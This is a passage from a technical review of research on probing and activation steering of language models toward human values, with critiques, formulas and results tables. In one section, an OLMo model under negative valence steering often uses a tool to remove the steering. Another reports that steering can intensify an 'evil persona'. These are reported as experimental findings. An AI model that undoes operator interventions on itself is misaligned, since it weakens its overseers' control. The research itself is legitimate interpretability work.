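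### Probing and intervention

Probing means training a simple classifier or regression to predict a property from hidden states. Only an intervention, such as steering, can show that a decision depends on that property.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that both rise when a text is about security, and the later layers use only the first to choose an answer. A probe with direction (0, 1), which uses only the second number, can detect security perfectly. Adding 5 × (0, 1) to the hidden state raises the probe's score by 5 but doesn't change the answer.

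*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls the two properties decodability and steerability. A probe can score well by accident. For example, if a red mug is the only target object in the training data, a probe for the target's position may only learn to locate the mug. To test steerability, researchers move the hidden state until the probe's output changes to a different position, then compare the robot's actions with what it would do if the object were there.

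The direction that best separates examples can be a poor one to steer with. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions. Steering along the best-separating direction raised the study's compliance score only from 0.132 to 0.156, and caused refusals and repetition. Steering at the same layer along the average of several probes trained on different kinds of instruction raised it to 0.530. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that complying with a user and agreeing on the facts were distinguishable in the hidden states, but steering along a direction computed from both could not target either one alone.

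### BACH-V: from descriptions of a value to decisions

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied both probing and steering to ten values, including patriotism, equality, integrity, courage and rest. The study tested six open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it related to the value. The researchers then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict these scores:

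P(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the output of the layer's MLP for one token. They kept the layer with the most accurate probe, usually one in the middle of the network, and used w as the value direction.

These probes learned to detect what a text is about, not what it favours. An essay attacking patriotism would presumably score high on the patriotism probe. ConVA's training pairs avoided this problem because both texts in a pair were about the same situation, but only one supported the value.

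Zhang and colleagues tested the directions at three levels.

| Level | Texts | Question for the steered model | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Explanations of sentences about the value, or of unrelated ones | Is the text related to the value? | Average stays near 50% |
| Concrete events | Stories, news and other texts that rarely settle the matter | Is the text related to the value? | Average rises with α |
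| Decisions | Stories that end with two options | What would you do, A or B? | Average rises with α |

Probing worked at all three levels. On average, each probe gave higher scores to texts about its own value than to texts about the other nine, even when the texts described events without naming the value. On the event texts, the probes' scores also agreed closely with ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

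The probing evidence for decisions is weaker than the name suggests. The researchers got those texts by asking the models to analyse stories "only from the perspective of human-value". A probe that recognises courage in such an analysis is detecting a discussion of courage, which may have little to do with how the model makes a choice.

### What steering did at each strength

To steer a model, Zhang and colleagues multiplied w by α and by a constant they set separately for each model and value, then added the result to the MLP output. For every text, they measured the probability that the model would answer "related" or pick the option that expressed the value.

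With no steering (α = 0), the probabilities for events and decisions were spread fairly evenly and averaged about 50%, partly because the researchers had removed texts on which the model was already nearly certain. Negative steering strengths shifted the distribution toward low probabilities and positive strengths toward high ones. Most of the movement came from texts whose probabilities had started near the middle of the range.

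Steering changed Llama 3 8B's choices in individual stories. In one, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to help a friend prepare for an interview and staying at work for a meeting that might lead to promotion. Steered along the integrity direction, it chose the meeting at α = −3 and α = 0, and the promise at α = 2. In another, it had to choose how to respond when a friend from a rival country brings up politics. Steered along the patriotism direction, it chose to discuss both perspectives at α = −1 and α = 0, but at α = 4 it chose to change the subject and emphasise its own nation's good side.

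These results fit the claim that the directions influence decisions, but BACH-V has no random-direction control. The instructions for writing the stories also always made option A the choice that matched the value, so steering that merely favoured the letter A would have looked like success for every value.

In one example, a story about a free dessert, option A was to accept it and option B was to decline. At α = −4 of the satiety direction, Llama 3 8B answered B but argued for accepting. At α = 0 and α = 1, it answered A but wrote out the text of the option to decline. As α increased, the letter changed from B to A, while the recommended action changed from accepting to declining.

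### Why judgements of abstract texts stayed put

For abstract texts, the average stayed near 50% at every strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable anchors that steering can't easily shift, or that the hidden states may lie in "safe regions" where a push of this size has no visible effect. In the paper's abstract, they favour the first explanation and treat it as a sign of how models organise values.

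The second seems more likely, and it may have nothing to do with abstraction. The abstract texts were extreme cases. The relevant half came from sentences that had to name the value, and the other half from sentences about things like wildflowers in a park. The model answered with near certainty each time, and the average was near 50% only because the two halves balanced out. For events, by contrast, GPT-4o was told to write stories whose relation to the value was ambiguous.

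A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "related" for every text.

- A text that starts at 50% rises to 73%.
- A text that starts at 99% rises to 99.6%, and one that starts at 1% rises to 2.7%. The average of these two goes from 50% to about 51%.

The same push has a large effect on ambiguous texts and almost none on clear ones. Testing whether abstract concepts really resist steering would require abstract texts, such as debatable definitions of patriotism, that start at similar probabilities to the concrete texts.

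A bad choice of layer can also produce a null result. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in multimodal models, steering often worked best at an earlier layer than probing did. By the time a concept is easiest to read, the output may already be largely determined. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push at one layer faded within a few layers, but a push across a range of layers lasted to the output. Neither effect explains the abstract result in BACH-V, because the same directions at the same layers changed the results of the other two tests. But both suggest that choosing layers by probe accuracy could have made steering look weaker than it is. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) chose their steering layer by how the output changed as steering strength increased, which is a more direct criterion.

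### Steering the answer or the letter

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering follows an answer's meaning or its letter label. They computed CAA directions from NormBank, a collection of behaviours that people consider taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. During this step, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and steered with the same directions.

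With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's log-probability by 4.63 relative to the contrasting answer. With reassigned letters, steering still favoured the original letter by 3.00 to 4.13. Its effect on the intended meaning ranged from +2.18 to −0.97, and in two of the five reassignments it pushed the model away from the judgement it was supposed to encourage.

A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length kept 96.3% of the letter effect, and the rest of the direction kept 1%. The effect nearly vanished when Gao and colleagues computed the direction from hidden states at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared. This is somewhat reassuring for BACH-V, whose training texts contained no answer letters.

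On Social Chemistry 101, another collection of moral judgements, the same kind of steering did follow the meaning of the answers more than their letters. But multiple-choice results can also be a poor guide to how steering affects free text. Gao and colleagues tested Panickssery's published directions on two Llama 2 models and found that the refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and none on free text. The sycophancy direction failed on multiple choice, as it had in Panickssery's own test, but made free text more sycophantic.

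### Hidden valence

If steering changes a model's words, the model may later react to those words rather than to the change in its hidden states. Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated these two influences in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. Valence is how good or bad a state feels, not a moral value. Telling a friend a painful truth may be honest and benevolent even if it feels bad, and accepting a bribe may feel good.

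Their valence direction is a mean difference between short passages about positive states, such as relief and contentment, and negative ones, such as dread and frustration. They projected out ten directions along which neutral passages vary. In each session, the model visited two zones with meaningless names, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers steered the model only during visits to one of the zones, then switched steering off and asked it which zone to continue in.

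The separation relies on the key-value (KV) cache, where a model stores numbers computed from the hidden states of earlier tokens so that it needn't recompute them. After a steered session, the cache still carries traces of the steering. Berg and Kaiser fed the same transcript through the model again without steering, which produced a clean cache with identical words. They measured preference for the steered zone as

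m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

The value of m with the clean cache gives the influence of the words. Subtracting it from the value with the original cache gives the additional influence of the stored hidden states.

In OLMo 2 32B, the descriptions and the stored states both had more influence as the steering dose grew. Positive steering made the descriptions more pleasant, and those descriptions alone made the model more likely to choose the zone. Keeping the original cache generally made this effect rise more steeply with the dose. Reprocessing a pleasant description with negative steering could reverse the model's preference, so the stored states could outweigh the words.

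In a second experiment, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering, and the researchers applied steering only while rebuilding the cache, so it could not affect the words. In one session, the model favoured a zone by 1.78 (odds of about 6 to 1) without steering and by 3.53 (about 34 to 1) at the full positive dose, so the hidden difference multiplied the odds nearly sixfold. The initial preference of 1.78 came from the descriptions, which happened to make one zone cosy and the other sterile. Across the seven models tested, the hidden influence was about as large as in the first experiment, with detectable differences of 11% to 16% in three of them.

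The hidden influence was robust in five of the seven models. Random directions and directions for contrasts such as indoor versus outdoor usually had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed, as expected. When they combined the two questions, the valence direction had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models.

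The direction seems to mark a zone as good or bad for anyone, so this result doesn't show that the model remembers how it felt. Steering during visits by a character called Maya had about the same effect on the model's own choice (0.99 to 1.08 times the size in three models). In a separate test, OLMo could call a tool to remove steering, and did so on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 7% under random directions. Berg and Kaiser didn't separate the effect of the hidden states from that of the words in this test, so the model may have been reacting to its own gloomy text.

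Switching value steering off therefore does not undo it. If an operator steers one reply toward security and does not steer the next, the model still uses the cache from the steered reply when it generates the next one. A gate like ConVA's would have the same problem in a long conversation unless the operator rebuilt the cache.

The experiments on OLMo's training history also show a gap between representing valence and acting on it. The valence direction was almost the same before and after the model's final training, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, so a probe would have found valence in both versions. Yet in the base model, hidden valence had almost no effect on choice. The effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

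### Knowing the better action and choosing another

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures the same kind of gap in agents that act over several steps. "Value" again means expected reward, so the parallel with moral values is only structural.

The agents, based on two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles or buy a product in WebShop, a simulated online shop. On the grid, a move had a higher value if it left a shorter path to the goal, given what the agent had seen so far. In the shop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that point and averaging its final rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the available actions.

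On the grid, the agent chose badly while the probe ranked the best action first in 34% to 58% of all states. The agent chose well while the probe ranked another action first in at most 1.8%. In the shop, the corresponding figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. In Qwen2.5 7B's shopping decisions, the probe was right in 86% of the cases where the model chose the worse product and 83% of those where it chose the better one, so the probe's accuracy is almost useless for predicting whether this model will choose well.

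The probe, rather than the model, might be computing the answer. The researchers trained the probe on correct rankings, so it might combine facts about the map in a way the model never does. Its success on grid positions that require a detour makes this less likely, since simple distance to the goal gives the wrong ranking there. The possibility is harder to rule out in the shop, where ranking products by word overlap with the shopping request was already a strong baseline.

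Steering gives the more useful evidence. A push along the probe's direction, just large enough to produce the desired change in its readout, had little effect on the agents' preferences. Luo and colleagues therefore tried a second method, Natural Value Transport, which learns how hidden states differ when the values of actions differ. In the shop, each training example compares two products, with a difference in value Δv and a difference in hidden state Δh. The method finds the vector b that makes bΔv match Δh as closely as possible, with a penalty λ on long vectors:

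b = Σ wᵢ Δvᵢ Δhᵢ / (Σ wᵢ Δvᵢ² + λ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of comparison i. The result is a weighted sum of hidden-state differences in which the clearest comparisons count most, so it closely resembles a mean-difference direction. Han and colleagues had likewise found that mean differences steered better than classifier weights. Both results make sense if training a probe picks out whatever predicts the value most efficiently, while a difference of hidden states contains everything that normally changes with the value, including what later layers use.

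Natural Value Transport shifted preferences more consistently than the probe's direction, especially in later layers. Neither random directions of the same length nor a version with shuffled training data reproduced the pattern consistently. The researchers then used the probe to pick an action and the new direction to push the model toward it. This raised Qwen2.5 32B's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452 and Qwen2.5 7B's success rate on the grid from 14% to 30%. The grid result may be partly due to a separate rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe scored highest.

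### When a direction controls a decision

To show that a direction controls a decision, researchers need a dose-response curve, a random-direction control and a test on kinds of decision not used to find the direction. The curve should rise at positive strengths and fall at negative ones while the text remains coherent. Some of Berg and Kaiser's non-valence directions moved choices the same way at positive and negative strengths, which suggests that the effect came from perturbing the hidden states at all.

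A steering experiment needs more than one random direction as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, though the intended direction had much larger effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also used a stricter control, repeating the whole extraction with shuffled labels. CAA produced an average gain of 0.124 on held-out cases, while all the controls stayed near zero. VALIGN's ablation of its value direction had no control of this kind.

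Testing on new types of decisions helps catch directions that work only in the format that produced them. AntiPaSTO used moral dilemmas, which were a good test because its training prompts contained none. Reassigning the answer letters is a simple version of the same test, and requiring free-text answers is a harder one.

The clearest positive case concerns preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task by how strongly the model preferred it, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores. They added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the first task's tokens and subtracted it at the second's. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the average length of a hidden state, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to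 0.99. A random direction had no effect. They ran every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first option can't explain the result.

This probe had an advantage over those in BACH-V because Gilg and colleagues trained it on the model's choices rather than on what a text was about. Even so, it predicted preferences best at layer 32 and steered the model best at layer 23.

The direction also worked when prompts gave the model other personas, moving the average probability from about 0.05 to 0.95. But the personas had different preferences, and the direction strengthened whatever the active persona already preferred. In open-ended conversations, pushing along it could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. So although the direction controlled choices very well, it could not keep a model's values the same from one persona to the next.

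## Whether value directions relate to each other as human values do

A direction can reliably control a model's choices and still represent something other than the value it is named after. One way to check is to compare it with directions for other values. People who care a lot about achievement tend to care more about power and less about everyone's welfare (universalism). If an achievement direction captures the value rather than just a way of picking certain answers, it should point roughly the same way as a power direction and away from a universalism direction.

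In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used seven steering methods to test whether directions for 20 values relate to each other as the values do in Schwartz's circle. Directions based on average hidden states followed the circle moderately well, while directions trained to produce the right answers barely followed it. The average-based directions may have done better partly because many of the texts express several values at once.

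### The texts

The dataset has 26,428 items, each with a question, a value, one answer that supports the value and one that doesn't appeal to it. About 97% come from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with values. Abootorabi and colleagues turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the positive answer. A language model wrote the negative answer, for example by objecting that a policy would cost too much. The 20 values are the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity, which counts as part of universalism.

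The negative texts in this dataset are meant to be neutral, whereas ConVA's expressed the opposite of a value. A power direction from this dataset therefore runs from practical objections to arguments about power, rather than from humility to power. In nearly all the items, the positive answer also supports a proposal and comes from a person, while the negative answer opposes it and comes from a model. All 20 directions probably share these differences.

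Abootorabi and colleagues checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89% valid. Most of the invalid answers still appealed to the value or differed too little from the positive answer.

### Comparing 20 directions with a circle

For each value, the researchers sampled 200 pairs and kept a tenth for testing. They defined a method's direction as the average change it makes to the hidden states at one layer, so they could also compare methods that don't simply add a vector. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one (centring), scaled the results to length 1 and computed the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs of directions.

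With 20 values on a circle, neighbours are 18° apart. For two values k steps apart, counting the shorter way round, the theoretical similarity is

T = cos(18° × k)

Caring for people close to you (part of benevolence) is one step from concern for equality and justice (part of universalism), so their theoretical similarity is T = cos 18° ≈ 0.95. Dominance over other people (part of power) is ten steps from caring, so T = cos 180° = −1. Values five steps apart have T = 0. The main score is the Spearman correlation between the theoretical and measured similarities, which is 1 if both put the 190 pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

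Centring has a large effect on these similarities. Suppose the raw directions are (5, 1) for caring and (5, −1) for dominance, where the first number is a component that all 20 directions share. Their cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92. If the average of all the directions is (5, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Centring is a sensible way to study how the values differ, but steering uses the raw directions. Adding (5, 1) to a hidden state moves it almost as far along the dominance direction as along the caring one.

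### Averaged and trained directions

Four of the methods use the hidden states of positive and negative texts. CAA averages the differences between them. Sparse activation steering (SAS) does the same, but first uses an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to convert each hidden state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. SphericalSteer rotates a hidden state toward the CAA direction without changing its length. ODESteer trains a classifier and moves the hidden state toward the positive side in many small steps.

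The other three methods work from the model's output. OPT searches for a vector that makes the positive answer more likely and the negative one less likely. BiPO does something similar with a training objective based on preferences between answers. COLD-Steer estimates how one training step toward the positive answers would change the hidden states.

In the table, "match" is the correlation with the circle, and "gain" is the percentage-point increase in how often the model picks the answer that supports the target value. Both models are base models, with no instruction tuning.

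| Method | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states, no steering | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |
| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

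On Qwen, OPT steered toward the target value about as well as SphericalSteer, but its directions hardly followed the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that methods can have similar accuracy and very different geometry. That holds for Qwen but not for Llama, where CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer gained more than twice as much as any other method.

They separate methods based on hidden states from methods trained on outputs. Separating methods that use mean differences from all the others would fit the results at least as well. CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer all use mean differences, whereas ODESteer relies on a classifier and does only slightly better than the raw hidden states.

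Many different output vectors can succeed in training, because they only have to change the answer. Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that the trained methods find shortcuts that have little to do with the value's meaning. The vectors might also just be noisy. Training two vectors for the same value from different starting points would help test this, since if those two don't resemble each other, they can hardly be expected to resemble the vectors for neighbouring values on the circle.

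The p-value for SAS on Qwen is below 10⁻¹³, but this overstates the certainty because the 190 pairs come from only 20 directions and so are not independent. Shuffling the order of the values would give a fairer baseline. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a shuffled circle as a control when detecting values in text. The split between the methods is still fairly robust, since it persisted with a fresh sample of texts and again after a language model paraphrased every question and answer.

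### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models matched the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 0.46 in the 9-billion one, and from 0.13 in the 1-billion Gemma 3 to 0.41 in the 12-billion one. In the raw hidden states of the Qwen models, the correlation did not rise steadily with size.

Abootorabi and colleagues also report that newer model families match better at similar sizes, but that finding depends on a figure of 0.37 for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B. Elsewhere they give 0.50 for what appears to be the same test, which would put Llama ahead of the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

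Instruction tuning weakened the match. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, CAA's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24, SAS's from 0.51 to 0.33 and that of the raw hidden states from 0.22 to 0.13. This matters because most people use instruction-tuned models. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and some directions change little with such training. Berg and Kaiser's valence direction, for example, was almost identical before and after OLMo's final training.

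Han and colleagues tested three smaller or older instruction-tuned models, using the axes shared by each model's intrinsic and prompted directions. They rotated and rescaled the axes to fit Schwartz's circle of values as closely as possible and measured the fit with R², where 1 is perfect. For the four broad groups of values, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.71, compared with 0.56 for random directions. For the ten separate values, it scored 0.29, compared with 0.23 for random directions, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.25 with both its own axes and random ones. These models seem to separate the broad groups somewhat but show little sign of the finer order within them.

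Another test used Moral Foundations Theory, which places care and equality in one family of moral concerns and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in another. The theory doesn't arrange these concerns in a circle, so Abootorabi and colleagues compared the average cosine between directions in the same family with the average between directions in different families. The difference was 0.04 to 0.10 for the four methods based on hidden states and −0.03 to 0.03 for the trained methods. This agrees with the main result, but six foundations give only 15 pairs, and on Llama the gap between ODESteer (0.038) and OPT (0.027) is small.

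### What steering one value does to the others

If the geometry matters in practice, steering toward caring should help more with questions about concern for equality than with questions about dominance. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value and measured the change in accuracy on questions about the other 19, which gave 380 results per method. Some directions raise accuracy on almost everything, and accuracy is easy to improve on some values, so the researchers removed each direction's average and each value's average from the results.

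Suppose steering toward caring raises accuracy by 12 points on concern and 4 points on dominance, when the averages predict 8 points for both. Subtracting the prediction leaves remainders of +4 and −4. Multiplying these by caring's theoretical similarities to concern and dominance, 0.95 and −1, gives +3.8 and +4. The transfer score is the average of all 380 products like these, so both results raise it.

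The hidden-state methods transferred in a more human-like way than the trained methods. Abootorabi and colleagues also measured whether the average remainder shrinks steadily as values get further apart, on a scale where 1 means a perfectly steady decline. On Qwen, the four hidden-state methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the trained methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the hidden-state methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, and the trained methods scored below zero.

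*Steering Geometry* describes this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but in the example, steering toward caring also raised accuracy on dominance by 4 points. A negative remainder shows only that a value gained less than expected from the averages. A general push toward value-laden arguments could well raise accuracy on all 20 tests, because every positive answer appeals to some value and the negative ones are supposed to appeal to none. Each result also comes from only about 20 questions, so one changed answer moves it by about 5 points.

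It is also unclear whether geometry is the best predictor of transfer. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the transfer score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the match to the circle and 0.78 with the plain accuracy gain. The gap between the correlations was larger, at 0.18, for another score based only on the order of the effects, but 14 cases are too few to settle the question.

If the value directions matched the circle perfectly, steering would still have side effects, but they would be easier to predict. An operator who steers toward security would know to expect more conformity too.

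### Texts that express several values

The most serious objection is that the circle is already in the dataset's labels if neighbouring values share more arguments than opposing ones do. An argument about free school meals, for example, might be labelled with caring, concern for equality and personal security, and the dataset turns each label into a separate item. The Touché part contains about 2.7 items per argument.

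Suppose two values share 60 of their 200 contrastive pairs, and the hidden-state differences from all the other pairs are unrelated. Their mean-difference directions would have a cosine of about 0.3, even if the model did not represent any relationship between the values. The real effect of shared pairs is probably smaller because shared arguments can have different negative answers for different values.

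The contrast between averaged and trained directions doesn't answer this objection, because overlapping texts could produce the same contrast. An averaged direction reflects whatever its texts have in common, while a direction trained on the output may not.

Abootorabi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a sample that favoured arguments with a single label. On Qwen, CAA's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and SAS's from 0.51 to 0.31. On Llama, CAA's fell from 0.50 to 0.43. The averaged directions still did much better than the trained ones. Only about half of the arguments in the new sample had a single label, because some values had too few of them, so it is still unknown how much of the match would remain without any overlap.

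The correlation for the raw hidden states also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen. Abootorabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the change of sample is partly responsible. But the raw figures are averages over the same kind of texts, so reducing the overlap should lower them too.

### Is the human circle the right standard?

Even texts with no overlap might reproduce the circle because of what their words mean. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) ran the 57 statements of a Schwartz questionnaire through embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector. After they subtracted the average vector, the similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with those in people's answers from 49 countries. Without this subtraction, opposing values didn't have negative similarities.

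A model may therefore represent caring and dominance as opposites because people write about them that way, regardless of what the model itself would choose. The transfer test helps because it measures the model's choices. But the model is choosing between the same kind of texts that the directions were derived from, so the test can't fully separate a preference for caring from a preference for texts about caring.

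*Value Faces* (2026) points out that psychologists derived the circle from how priorities vary together across people, not from how similar the values are in one person's mind. A closer equivalent for models would be a population of varied respondents. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses language models to simulate populations of respondents and computes how the ten values vary together across their answers. It then maps the values in two dimensions and scores how closely the map matches one made from human data.

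Human data doesn't fit a circle perfectly either. In *Value Faces*, which rated the values people showed in conversations, average correlations fell from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposing ones. The rank correlation between distance on the circle and similarity was −0.54, about as strong as SAS's 0.51. The two studies measured different things, but the comparison suggests 0.5 is not a low score.

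A model could also have a coherent structure of its own. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five values from models' outputs, and these formed a different circle, with social responsibility near rule-following and risk-taking opposite it. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared how 12 models and 35 people ranked 140 moral statements. They treated the human ranking as a reference for that sample, not as universal morality. They found that a good overall score can hide mismatches in particular areas.

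Jin and colleagues compared ConVA's directions at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B. Values in the same broad group had similar directions, but so did some pairs that oppose each other in human values, including security and self-direction. They concluded that language models don't replicate the human value system.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, since they describe no centring step. A component common to all ten directions would make opposing values look similar, as in the example with (5, 1) and (5, −1). The model was also small and instruction-tuned, both of which were associated with a poorer match in *Steering Geometry*. For anyone using ConVA, though, the uncentred similarity is the relevant one, because adding the security direction would also move a hidden state toward self-direction, even though "freely" was one of the words that distinguished the negative texts for security.

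### Steering with the model's own structure

An operator could also learn how a particular model's values affect one another and plan accordingly. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, looked for such effects in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They had the models play 100 invented people with different jobs and personalities and answer questions about 17 values and traits, such as achievement, empathy and social cynicism. They also chose 25 sparse-autoencoder features that were active at the words "your values" in the prompt, and steered the models by amplifying one feature at a time.

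This produced 2,525 sets of scores. An algorithm searched them for values that stayed related after accounting for the others, and drew a causal graph with arrows between values. Kang and colleagues then tested the graph on new roles and questions. If the graph was right, steering that changed one value would also change the values downstream of it and leave the rest the same. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw another graph using Schwartz's theory and common sense.

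Each cell shows how often the values that the graph marked as downstream changed, followed by how often the other values did.

| Model and type of steering | Model's own graph | GPT-4o's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, role prompts | 69%, 56% | 51%, 60% |
| Gemma 2B, features | 57%, 51% | 43%, 53% |
| Llama 3 8B, role prompts | 57%, 47% | 45%, 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 74%, 46% | 49%, 55% |

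For feature steering, the model's own graph was quite informative in Llama but only slightly informative in Gemma. GPT-4o's graph was misleading, because the values it marked as downstream changed less often than the others in all four cases.

This is mainly evidence that GPT-4o's guesses were poor, though Kang and colleagues take it as evidence that models' values have a different structure from human ones. Several of the 17 items, such as anxiety disorder and breadth of interest, are not among Schwartz's values, and Schwartz's circle describes which values conflict, not which ones cause others to change.

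Feature steering had fewer side effects than role prompts. It changed about four values on average in each model, while a role prompt changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. That reduction came from the type of steering. The graph adds a forecast of them, which could help an operator choose a feature whose side effects are acceptable. The forecast is rough, partly because Kang and colleagues counted any difference in a value's average score as a change, so a single different answer could count as a side effect.

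## Steering toward several values at once

Someone deciding whether to leave home for a career opportunity may have to weigh achievement against caring for their family. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and identified 92 requests for personal advice. In 23 of those requests, two central values conflicted.

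One way to steer toward several values at once is to compute a direction for each value and add the relevant ones together. This works only if each direction controls its own value, and in experiments so far the directions mostly haven't. Directions for different values tend to share a large component, and removing it makes them more distinct but doesn't give reliable control over each value. Steering worked best as a supplement to a prompt that names the values.

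### One compliance direction for 21 values

Mittal and colleagues developed VIAS (value-isolating activation steering) for organisations that want a model to follow their code of conduct. They tested it on PROTECT, a collection of workplace scenarios tagged with the values they involve, out of 21 organisational values such as confidentiality, integrity and innovation. The 800 test scenarios have about four tags each. Without steering, three small models complied with 87–88% of the tagged values, but with every tagged value in only 61–64% of scenarios.

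The researchers first built contrastive pairs by having the model write two responses to each scenario, one under a prompt to uphold all the tagged values and one under a prompt to violate them all. The direction for a value was the mean difference over the pairs tagged with it. The 21 directions were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.94 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.91 in Mistral 7B and 0.94 in Phi-3.5 mini.

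When a scenario involves both confidentiality and innovation, the same two responses go into both values' averages, and they differ on both values. Over many scenarios, each average mostly captures the general difference between complying and violating. Each value's direction had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.99 with that general difference, so changing the weights of the 21 directions hardly changes the combined steering direction.

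The shared direction was also weak. Steering along it changed the share of fully compliant scenarios by at most two percentage points from the baseline in all three models. Steering the opposite way should have caused violations, but did so only in Mistral.

### Leaving one value out of the prompt

VIAS keeps the mean difference but changes the pairs. Both responses in a pair come from prompts that ask for compliance, but one prompt lists all the scenario's values and the other leaves one out. For a project that uses customer data, the first prompt might list privacy, integrity and innovation, and the second only privacy and integrity. The difference between the responses should mostly reflect innovation.

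A judge model, Qwen2.5 32B, checks every pair. A pair passes only if the judge finds that the first response follows the omitted value, the second does not, and both comply with at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 remained for Qwen, 753 for Phi and 803 for Mistral.

The average absolute cosine fell to 0.09 in Qwen, 0.10 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. Some of this drop may be noise. Each of Qwen's directions is an average over only about 18 pairs, and averages of so few noisy differences will point different ways even when the underlying signal is the same. Splitting each value's pairs in half and comparing the two resulting directions would show how much of the separation is real.

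### What VIAS adds to a prompt

The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model complied with every tagged value. The values prompt lists those values and includes an instruction to follow them. Fine-tuning trained the model on its own compliant responses using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 mini |
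|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| Values prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| VIAS | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| VIAS and values prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

VIAS alone did worse than the prompt alone in Qwen and Mistral. Combining VIAS with the prompt did best in all three models, but its gains over the prompt alone in Qwen (2.3 points) and Mistral (3.1 points) are not statistically significant. In Qwen, the combination succeeded in 77 scenarios where the prompt alone had failed, and failed in 59 where the prompt alone had succeeded. Only Phi gained clearly, by 12.1 points, with steering at layer 16. Steering at layer 27, where a classifier detected the values most accurately, did not help.

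All these gains may be somewhat overstated. When Mittal and colleagues plot compliance against steering strength, the peaks match the scores in the table, which suggests that they chose the strengths using the test scenarios.

This version of VIAS averages all the retained pairs into a single vector and adds it in every scenario, so the results in the table also don't come from steering toward separate values. Because each pair contrasts a response that covers a value with one that leaves it out, the vector may mostly encode covering every value on the list.

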